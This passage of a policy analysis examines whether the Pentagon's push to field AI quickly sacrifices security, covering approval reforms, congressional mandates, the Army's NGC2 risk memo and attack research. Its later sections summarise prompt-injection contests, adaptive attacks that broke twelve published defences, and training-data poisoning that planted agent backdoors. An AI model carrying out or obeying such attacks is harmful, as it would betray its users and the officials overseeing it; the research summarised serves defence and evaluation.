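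If one project leader delivers an AI planning tool in March without an attack test, and another delivers a similar tool in May after two months of red-team testing, the first would look better in the March and April reports. The second would look better only if somebody broke into the first tool and its operators noticed. In GAO's weapon tests, operators often failed to notice break-ins.

Hegseth listed the "blockers" he wanted his officials to remove, including authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive requirements that are not set by statute. Many security rules are the department's own policies, so the board probably has wide latitude to waive them. The strategy does not show how often the board has used this power or whether it has waived any security rule.

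The rules on data have a similar imbalance. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days, but agreeing requires no justification. The office must still follow security guidelines when it releases data.

In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research it usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend, so a badly aligned targeting aid could fail with no enemy involved. On that reading, Hegseth is accepting a different risk from insecurity. But the same testing time is often used to check both alignment and security, and an official who takes the sentence as general guidance on risk would probably cut it.

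Security does appear elsewhere in the strategy. One of the seven projects is to write a playbook for "rapid and secure AI agent development", and the department is to help set standards for secure data centres. Hegseth's January definition of responsible AI, quoted in Lawfare, includes AI capabilities "employed securely". So the Pentagon's leaders had thought about security, unlike many of the students who stored passwords in plain text. However, they set a number, a deadline and a monthly report for speed but not for security.

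### From application to approval

An ATO is a designated official's formal decision to accept a system's security risk on the government's behalf and allow people to use the system.

Suppose a firm wants to sell the Army a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports. Under the traditional process, the Risk Management Framework, officials first rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. They use the rating to choose protections, such as encryption, access rules and activity logs. Engineers install these, then assessors check them and list the remaining weaknesses. The authorising official then approves the chatbot, with or without conditions, or rejects it. After approval, staff are supposed to keep watching for new risks.

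*SWIFT to Launch May 1*, a briefing by the law firm PilieroMazza, cites a January 2025 report by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, which found that manual reviews and extensive documentation were slowing the delivery of critical software. Such delays are a bigger problem for AI because vendors may release new models during a review. If a review took six months and the vendor released a new model every two, the approved model would be three versions behind when it was first used.

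Officials began two reforms in 2025. On 24 April Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, signed the memo behind the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative*. The steps, as slides from her office, the DoD CIO (2025), set them out, are these:

1. The Pentagon publishes its requirements, so that suppliers know how it will judge them.
2. The supplier provides evidence that it meets them.
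3. An outside assessor checks the evidence.
4. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the software.
5. Automated tools monitor the software while people use it.

The assessor examines 12 risk factors, from the supplier's cybersecurity to its financial health, according to DevX. The supplier and the assessor also each submit a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside the product. The Pentagon planned to have AI compare the two lists, which could reveal components that the assessor found but the supplier did not list.

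This check can find undeclared components, but not a flaw in a component that both lists include. An ordinary list of software components also leaves out a model's training data, so the check could miss data poisoning. If suppliers choose and pay their assessors, Anderson's complaint about the Common Criteria laboratories would apply here too. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reported that, after more than 400 responses from industry, the Pentagon settled on standard requirements, outside audits of how suppliers develop software, and AI for the repetitive compliance work.

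In the other, broader reform, the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the older framework, which it said left systems vulnerable and slowed the delivery of secure ones. The new process has five phases, which are design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten principles include continuous monitoring, testing informed by real threats, and letting one office reuse another's assessments.

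Reuse saves time when the earlier assessment was good. When it was poor, every office that relies on it repeats the mistake.

Read literally, the order of the phases would let some troops use a system before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Engineers build security in as the system reaches its "initial operating capability", normally the point at which a first unit can use it, and the comprehensive tests come later, before "full operating capability". However, monitoring starts "at deployment", in the phase after testing, which suggests that testing comes before use. How officials interpret these terms matters because the test office has already found that early fielding left it without enough data to judge some weapons.

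Arrington argued for the change partly on security grounds. Every patch changes the software, so an approval that applies only to a fixed version discourages patching. Faster approval could help programmes like the one that told GAO it could need months to test a patch. Continuous monitoring is less useful against an attack that stays dormant. For example, a targeting model poisoned to ignore tanks with a certain marking would probably look normal until it encountered one.

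The Risk Management Framework did not disappear at once, although Sivesind (2025), in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*, described the new construct as its replacement. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to standardise and modernise the framework across the armed services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. This suggests that the framework was still in use.

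### Security duties from Congress

Three weeks before the January strategy, Congress wrote AI security into the annual defence act, the NDAA. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Pentagon to have a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of its AI. The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, including prompt injection, model tampering, and malicious code hidden in model files, and set standards for testing and monitoring.

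The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for AI and then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, so that firms that build, run or store AI for the Pentagon follow it. The framework must cover data poisoning, theft and disloyal insiders, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. GAO had found weapon contracts that required resistance to fungus but omitted cybersecurity. A binding procurement rule would make it harder to leave security out of AI contracts.

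However, Congress required the secretary, when writing the rules, to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. This is sensible in principle because having a product sooner can be worth some extra flaws, as in the model by Arora and colleagues. But the result depends on who assesses the drawbacks, and that is the secretary, who had called slowness the greater risk.

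Other provisions of the act also favour speed in some cases and security in others, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows. Officials who grant ATOs for cloud software now face mandatory time limits. The secretary must give Congress a specified certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement. The Pentagon may not use AI from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, except under case-by-case waivers. It must also classify its "technical debt", the future cost of expedient choices in software, which firms take on when they release products first and fix them later.

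The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft, would write the January strategy's 30-day target into law. The Pentagon would aim to deploy models on its shared AI platforms within 30 days of public availability, but it would also have to test their security, including by simulated attack, and check their supply chains. That strategy left this security work unspecified. The annual progress reports to Congress would cover the 30-day objective.

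The same draft would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and protect people who report in good faith. In the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm that any fix was in place before troops continued using the system. On 22 July 2026, the House voted 219 to 206 to pass its version of the bill, which included the reporting programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not yet begun debating its own version.

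### The presidential memorandum and its deadlines

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in defence and intelligence. The first of its four policy pillars, adoption, would make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The third, assurance, requires rigorous security measures, including testing, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems.

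Agencies must also ensure that no enemy or company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect a unit from a supplier that withdraws its model during a war, and from a hostile change disguised as an update. But slow approval could delay a legitimate security patch, so the procedure will need to be quick.

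Trump gave officials the same 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models and to write a baseline of security practices. The 30-day target had been set about five months earlier. The table lists the main dates in the strategy, the act and the memorandum. The dates for U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) and the 180-day periods in the act are counted from its enactment on 18 December 2025.

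| What officials must do | Source of the order | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an AI cybersecurity policy | Defence act, section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on security rules for contractors | Defence act, section 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| First demonstrations of the seven projects | January strategy | 9 July 2026 |
| Report to Congress on AI security practices | Defence act, section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
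| Issue a policy on AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | by late September 2026 |
| Submit baseline security practices and test methods for review | NSPM-11 | by late October 2026 |
| Assess major AI systems | Defence act, section 1533 | 2028 |

Several of these documents go to congressional committees or White House reviewers, so outsiders can't tell from the lack of a public report whether officials have met the deadline. Some of the funding is also uncertain. Trump asked for a test range for national security AI, but only if Congress pays for it.

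The memorandum justifies haste on the grounds that other countries use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, but it gives no examples. Even if the claim is true, it does not show whether those countries protect their systems from attack better or worse than the United States does.

### Rules for AI-written code

AI can also bring flaws into software that has no AI in it, because programmers now use it to write code. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed an instruction on AI-assisted programming on 31 August 2026, effective 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages programmers to use AI but classes the result as "unverified input". AI-written code must pass the same reviews and security tests as any other code, and a human must approve AI-generated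 changes to functions critical to security or safety.

Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software. If researchers later find that a model tends to write faulty login checks, the Pentagon could look up which programs to examine. Programmers may paste non-public code into an AI tool only if the tool runs on the department's own systems and the department has approved it.

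The instruction keeps developers fully accountable for the code. Economists would approve of placing the burden on people who can prevent the harm, but only if those people have time to do it. If a programmer used to write and review 200 lines a day and AI now produces 2,000, a careful review takes about ten times as long. The rule will be hard to follow if the schedule allows for the faster writing but not for the extra reviewing. The instruction does at least require training in the vulnerabilities that AI commonly writes into code, so it addresses developers' ignorance as well as their haste.

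### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil shows how quickly the Pentagon can act. It launched the month before the January strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By the end of August 2026, it offered models from three competing vendors. Under the strategy, the Pentagon aims to provide such models "at all classification levels".

Officials approve a platform of this kind for data up to a set level of sensitivity. A higher level normally requires stricter control of the computers, the network and the people with access. These controls protect what users type from outsiders, but they do much less against prompt injection, because the malicious instructions arrive in a document that the user is allowed to open. A platform could therefore meet every condition for handling secrets and still follow instructions hidden in a supplier's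 brochure.

### The Army's "very high risk" memo

The fullest public record of haste in a defence AI programme concerns the U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, or NGC2. It brings data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles together on one screen, and the Army is building AI into it. In 2025 the Army awarded a $100 million prototype contract to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. The general in charge of Army Futures Command said the deal rested on "shared purpose, speed, and trust", according to the Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. Anduril said its prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

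On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo that rated it "very high risk". Chiulli thought it likely that an enemy could get into the platform and stay there undetected. The reasons, as a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) listed them, were these:

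- Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The platform kept no log of what users did.
- It ran other firms' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment.
- One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment.

The Pentagon had known about the first two protections for decades, because its Orange Book required activity logs in systems rated C2 or higher and clearance rules in those rated B1 or higher. Ignorance at the Pentagon therefore cannot explain why a military prototype lacked both in 2025, although the contractors' programmers may not have known about them.

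Chiulli gave another explanation in the memo, describing what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process". Pomerleau quoted the passage in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, an article for the news site Breaking Defense. It is better evidence for Kallberg's claim than anything from Netscape, Microsoft or the makers of pump controllers, because Chiulli wrote it at the time, from inside the programme, and connected the rush with a missing safeguard. However, Chiulli hedged with the word "seems", and the quoted passages do not identify anyone who dropped a protection to meet a deadline.

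Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true even if the memo was right, since many of the listed flaws were in other firms' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting out and reducing such risks. Collins (2025), writing for a trade publication, reported that the Army had identified and resolved the risks.

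The claim that everything was fixed may be slightly overstated. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a second-hand digest from Particle.news, reports Garciga as saying that the Army resolved most problems within days or weeks but that one application still needed work. These assurances also come from the organisations responsible for the system, not from an independent retest.

Unitronics' quick password fix suggested that a tight schedule was not to blame. NGC2 had far less time, so its schedule may have been a cause even if the repairs really took only days or weeks. If a prototype has to work in eight weeks, two weeks of security work would take up a quarter of the schedule, which gives the team a real reason to put it off.

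The Army can reasonably argue that a prototype is meant to reveal problems. The authorising official found NGC2's problems and reported them bluntly before the Army had put the system into general use. GAO described comparable flaws in slower programmes, some of them known but unfixed. If the Army did fix most of NGC2's flaws within weeks, building and repairing it quickly may have worked better than a slow programme would have.

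The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft defence act in Congress would withhold half of the programme's money until the Pentagon met certain conditions. The U.S. Army announced in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (22 June 2026) that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril leading work on the data layer that the applications share.

### How the Army describes the system now

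By summer 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The Army tested it in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, California, and invited a few reporters, including one from Axios. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and that the Army excludes vendors that fall short. Scans continue while soldiers use the software. If the Army does this consistently, it has answered Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications.

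Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning. That claim is hard to reconcile with the September 2025 memo, though it may be true of the version that followed.

Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the divisions testing NGC2, said the Army does not build everything first and scan it afterwards because "it would take forever". He argues that frequent small checks make the programme both faster and safer, and Mozilla's experience with six-week releases gives this some support. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* reports that a speaker at the Army software forum that June made a similar point about delivering software quickly and securely, and called for a move away from "legacy cybersecurity mentalities".

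Ellis also described a conflict between security and ease of use that better scheduling would not remove. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Soldiers will look for ways around such a requirement. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further checks running in the background. The change makes the tablet easier to use under fire, but security then depends more on those background checks if an enemy captures a tablet whose owner has already logged in.

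During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators examined whether somebody had compromised it. Axios did not report their conclusion, so the incident could have been an intrusion, a bug or a false alarm. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets.

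Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside the trials for the past year and passed its findings to the developers. The command is part of the Army, which is also buying the system, and Axios did not report the findings. The Army has asked for $4 billion for fiscal year 2027 to continue testing and building NGC2, which Ellis called "ready but not done".

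## Attack tests on AI like that which militaries buy

The Army scans NGC2's applications for mistakes in code that programmers wrote. But most of an AI model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts as it works through examples, and nobody can check those numbers line by line. A model can therefore have weaknesses that a code scan would miss, on top of the ordinary flaws in the software around it.

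### What AI adds to ordinary flaws

Small changes to an input can mislead a model. Someone who has a copy of an image recogniser can calculate which changes to a picture would push the recogniser furthest towards a wrong answer. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) recounts a famous example, a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern that made a program classify it as a rifle.

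Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Like a Modbus controller, it cannot reliably tell who sent an instruction.

The buyer of a commercial model also has to trust the supplier, who normally provides a finished model, or just access to one, without the training data. Inspecting the data would help only a little, because much of it comes from the public web and there is too much for anyone to read.

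These weaknesses are harder to repair than an unchecked buffer. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported on a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its normal work, and sometimes no fix is feasible. They therefore expected developers to be more likely to leave AI systems in use despite known vulnerabilities.

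### Two public contests

Much of the best public evidence on prompt injection comes from contests that offer prize money for making AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues |
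|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The two contests set different tasks, so the last row doesn't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In the first, participants could type their attack directly to the agent or hide it in data the agent would read. The organisers also counted successes by session, and hidden instructions worked in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 percent. The second contest allowed only hidden instructions, and attackers generally had to conceal the attack from the user as well. In one scenario, they had to make an agent checking somebody's email mark an urgent message about a contract as read, leave it out of the summary, and give no sign that anything was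 wrong.

In the second contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is worrying for software that reads material from an enemy. If an enemy planted 200 documents, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one worked.

But Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. Participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An enemy would have to find this out, and might never learn which attempts had failed. Many of the paper's authors worked for companies whose models were in the contest, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

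More capable models were not reliably safer in either contest, which matters for a buyer that mainly cares how soon it gets the latest model. GenAI.mil launched with a Gemini model, but the contest can't show how vulnerable the military version is, because that version may differ from the one tested and have further protections.

### Twelve defences under a second attack

Researchers have proposed many defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with new attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

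The difference was how hard the testers tried. The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic methods not adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adapted their methods to each defence, had a computer try many variations, and kept the ones that came closest to working. They also ran a contest for human attackers.

Two of the defences reminded the model which instructions to trust, one by marking text and the other by repeating the user's request. Known attacks beat them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adapted attacks beat them more than 95 percent of the time. Another defence trained the model on examples of attacks, and its failure rate rose from 2 to 96 percent when the attacks were adapted. In one case, a separate filter that looks for suspicious text did slightly better, letting through 71 percent of attacks. On a subset of the tests,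 the automatic search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants between them beat every defence.

Nasr's team assumed an attacker who had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, knew how the defence worked. These assumptions are normal in security research. The tests show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how often a hurried amateur would beat them. The researchers still thought filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

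The study is relevant to the argument about haste because the designers of these defences had set out to make models secure, and had not left security until after a product launch. Some may have hurried to publish, and better testing would have exposed the weaknesses sooner but would not have produced a defence that worked.

### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether poisoning a large model requires a fixed share of its training data, as it once seemed, which would make larger models harder to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to create a backdoor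 that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

Attacks using 100 documents failed, but attacks using 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, or about one word in 600,000. An attacker therefore does not need to place more documents when the supplier collects more data.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

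Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the early training data of smaller models, with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. In the largest model, with a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the backdoor survived the clean training and fired at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of test requests. A success rate of only about 8 percent per try would produce that figure if all requests were equally susceptible. With a rarer trigger, the backdoor fired for only 10.5 percent of requests.

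In that experiment, poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, which is a lot for an outsider to slip in. Hu and colleagues found that the attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005 percent. By their figures, that is about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents.

A military buyer could not have found this backdoor with normal acceptance tests. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard ability tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model of the same size, and they almost never misbehaved without the trigger. Neither study shows that anyone has done this to a commercial model. Commercial models are much larger than these, and suppliers may filter their data, so the experiments don't measure the danger in any particular product.

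### AI servers with no login

Attacks on the model itself are new, but civilian AI developers have also repeated the old mistake of releasing software without a built-in login. Ollama, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own machine, has none, so anyone who can connect to it can use the owner's computing power or delete the models.

For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet for such servers almost every day for a year. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on one day only. For five known vulnerabilities, fewer than 3 percent of the affected addresses ever showed an upgrade to a repaired version. That low rate may exaggerate the owners' carelessness, because half of all the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and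 many servers may have gone offline or changed address before their owners upgraded them.

An earlier count was much higher. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a search engine for internet devices and reported 320,102 public AI services as of 20 April 2025, including 155,423 running Ollama. Xu's team recorded its highest daily count five days later, at only 16,821. The search engine's index may have kept the addresses of servers that had gone offline, which would explain why its figure is so close to Xu's total for the whole year. The larger count also includes general programming tools, such as Jupyter Notebook, that have many uses besides AI.

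Even by the lower figures, strangers could reach thousands of AI servers, as they could the controllers in American water plants. The developers could have required a login, since network software has had logins for decades. Haste may explain why they didn't, but Xu and colleagues described a design that puts ease of adoption first, with installation by a single command. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer. The official package for Docker, a common way of running server software, accepts them from anywhere, and many tutorials include a step that opens the ordinary installation too. This resembles Microsoft's decision to install a web server by default. The scans do not show whether any of the servers belonged to a military.

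### From the laboratory to the battlefield

In 2019 the Belfer Center at Harvard listed the military among the five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. A 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, published by the research institute RAND, concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI posed less risk than academic research implied.

The RAND researchers began with a small experiment on standard photographs, in which their image recogniser was right 73 percent of the time. Keeping the model secret gave little protection. An attacker who knew everything about it could reduce its accuracy to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18 percent.

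This does not necessarily contradict their conclusion, because in the experiment they altered the image files directly. In a war, an attacker would need access to the other side's network to do that, and could then do more damage in simpler ways. Without that access, the attacker has to change the object itself with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces, and the change has to work from whatever height and angle the drone sees it, and in whatever light. The Dakota Digital Academy gives the example of a sweater with a pattern that hides its wearer from recognition software in a controlled setting but is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

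RAND's imagined military system also combined cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. An attacker who could hide a missile launcher from the camera 60 percent of the time, and from the radar and the signal interceptors 30 percent of the time each, would evade all three only about 5 percent of the time if the failures were independent. But if a detection by any one sensor is enough to raise the alarm, there will be more false alarms. RAND also found that ordinary ways of hiding things, such as camouflage nets, are often cheaper and more effective than attacks on the AI.

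RAND's conclusion is limited because its study did not cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, or decoys, which try to make the system see targets that aren't there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but adds that an attacker with access to the network can often attack an AI system's ordinary software more easily than its mathematics.

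*Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. In describing SABER, its programme to build a red team for military AI, DARPA acknowledged that the operational risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use.

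SABER's planned tests are closer to war than RAND's photographs were. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes tests involving a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, may combine ordinary hacking with physical objects, and gets varying amounts of information about its target. The results would be better evidence on defence AI than any of the contests, but the tests are still plans, and a military has good reason to keep the results secret.

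### What an isolated network keeps out

Many military systems run on networks not connected to the internet. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter on Air Force testing, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. Isolating a network is part of such a defence, but how much it helps depends on how the attack reaches the system.

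| Attack | What isolating the network does |
|---|---|
| A stranger connects to a server with no login | Stops it, unless the attacker gets inside or has help there |
| An intruder alters images between the sensor and the model | Makes it much harder |
| An enemy paints a misleading pattern on a vehicle | Nothing, because the camera has to look at the enemy |
| An enemy hides instructions in a document | Nothing once somebody brings the document in, but stolen data is harder to send out |
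| A poisoned model arrives from the supplier | Does not remove the backdoor, but may limit what it can do |

The backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues made the agent download a program, so it would have achieved little on a computer that could not reach the internet. A backdoor that made a targeting model ignore vehicles with a certain marking would not need a connection. Isolating a computer can also delay fixes, because somebody has to carry every new version of the software to it.

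### AI that finds flaws

AI also helps people find ordinary flaws faster. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) found that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, and that defenders can use it to find vulnerabilities in source code. In February 2026, for example, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and required no second proof of identity, both familiar forms of neglect. In June, investigators described another attacker who had AI agents read security research, turn it into new techniques, and test malicious code against different security products.

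These are examples from industry reports and do not measure how much time AI saves. GAO also noted that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team of people and AI got much further on the hardest problem than any team of AI alone. But some of the AI agents lacked the administrator rights that certain tools need, so the result may be partly due to the set-up, and it is weak evidence about newer agents.

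If AI can read unfamiliar code quickly, new products will probably lose some of the protection they get while attackers are still learning the code, which makes a hurried release riskier. Suppose a new program has 40 flaws and a widely available AI tool can find 30 of them in a day. If the developer releases the program without running the tool, an attacker may have those 30 flaws by the second day of sales. Running the tool first and fixing what it finds would leave very little for an attacker with the same tool. The tool also makes it quicker to check a program before release, because the search takes one day instead of several months, although the developer still has to repair the 30 flaws.

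AI may not speed up repair as much as attack. Suppose the vendor and an attacker both find a flaw 60 days after release, the vendor takes 20 days to write a patch, and customers take another 40 to install it. The attacker has 60 days to use the flaw. If AI cuts the search to 5 days and the patch-writing to 2, the attacker has only 42 days, but they begin 5 days after release instead of 60. Most of the remaining delay is in testing and installation, so a weapon programme that needs months to test a patch gains little from getting it about two weeks sooner.

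### Neglected and unsolved problems

Developers could have fixed many of the flaws that testers and attackers have found in AI systems if they had had more time and used it for security. These flaws include AI servers with no login and the NGC2 prototype's lack of activity logs and access limits. Engineers know how to build all of these features, and anyone can check whether a system has them.

More time before launch would not have given developers a dependable defence against misleading inputs or prompt injection. In 2020 CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, called AI's vulnerability to slightly altered inputs a major and so far unsolved challenge. By then, by RAND's count, researchers had published thousands of papers on such attacks and defences in seven years. The 12 defences broken in 2025 suggest that the problem remains unsolved for language models. More time would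 have helped partly against poisoning. A supplier can control its sources better and train further on clean data, but it has no sure way to show that a finished model contains no backdoor.

Security work may still reduce the problem, even though it remains unsolved. In the second contest, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. The results don't show how much of this gap is due to security work, but a buyer who compared how often attacks succeed against different models could at least avoid the most vulnerable ones.

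Haste can also affect the decision to use a system with an unsolved flaw. Suppose an AI agent summarises intercepted messages and can also send orders to units. Its developers can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions hidden in a message. They can stop it from sending orders, or require an officer to approve each one, and neither measure requires new research. GAO lists similar options for AI security tools, including human approval of important actions and a simpler backup system in case the AI fails. A team that leaves out such limits to meet a deadline has neglected security, even though nobody knows how to fix the flaw in the model.

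## Arguments for and against a repeat in defence AI

Whether a military deploys a flawed AI system depends on who decides and what they would gain or lose by waiting. Analysts of military technology disagree about how these decision-makers will behave.

### Rivalry between states

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. Scholars usually use the term only for abnormally fast growth in military spending, and AI research received about 0.7 percent of the American defence budget in 2020. Rodriguez, summarising a later interview with Scharre, put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

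But Scharre thought that merely believing in a race could do damage. A state that wants to field AI before its rivals may cut its testing short, and its rivals may then do the same. He compared this to companies rushing to beat others to market with self-driving cars.

His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The records of Netscape, Microsoft and the pump controllers don't show anyone knowingly dropping a precaution to meet a deadline, as people did here. However, the Osprey case didn't involve AI, the precaution concerned safety rather than security, and the deadline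 came from the budget rather than a foreign rival.

Scharre also answered the objection that the Pentagon is too slow to rush anything. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, argues that a lead over rivals does not guarantee security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and new technology soon spreads to states that may spend less on safety. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar case about law, arguing that governments remove safeguards because they fear a rival will dominate AI.

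One reply is that a military's rivals gain more directly from a breach than a firm's rivals do. If a browser leaks credit card numbers, the thieves profit, and rival browser makers gain only indirectly. But anyone who tampers with a military's targeting system is probably acting for the rival state it was trying to stay ahead of. Rivalry therefore gives a military a reason to make its systems secure that firms mostly lack.

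An arms race does not have to lower standards either. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed formal methods for limiting nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West use this history to criticise AI companies that cite a race with China as a reason for weaker standards.

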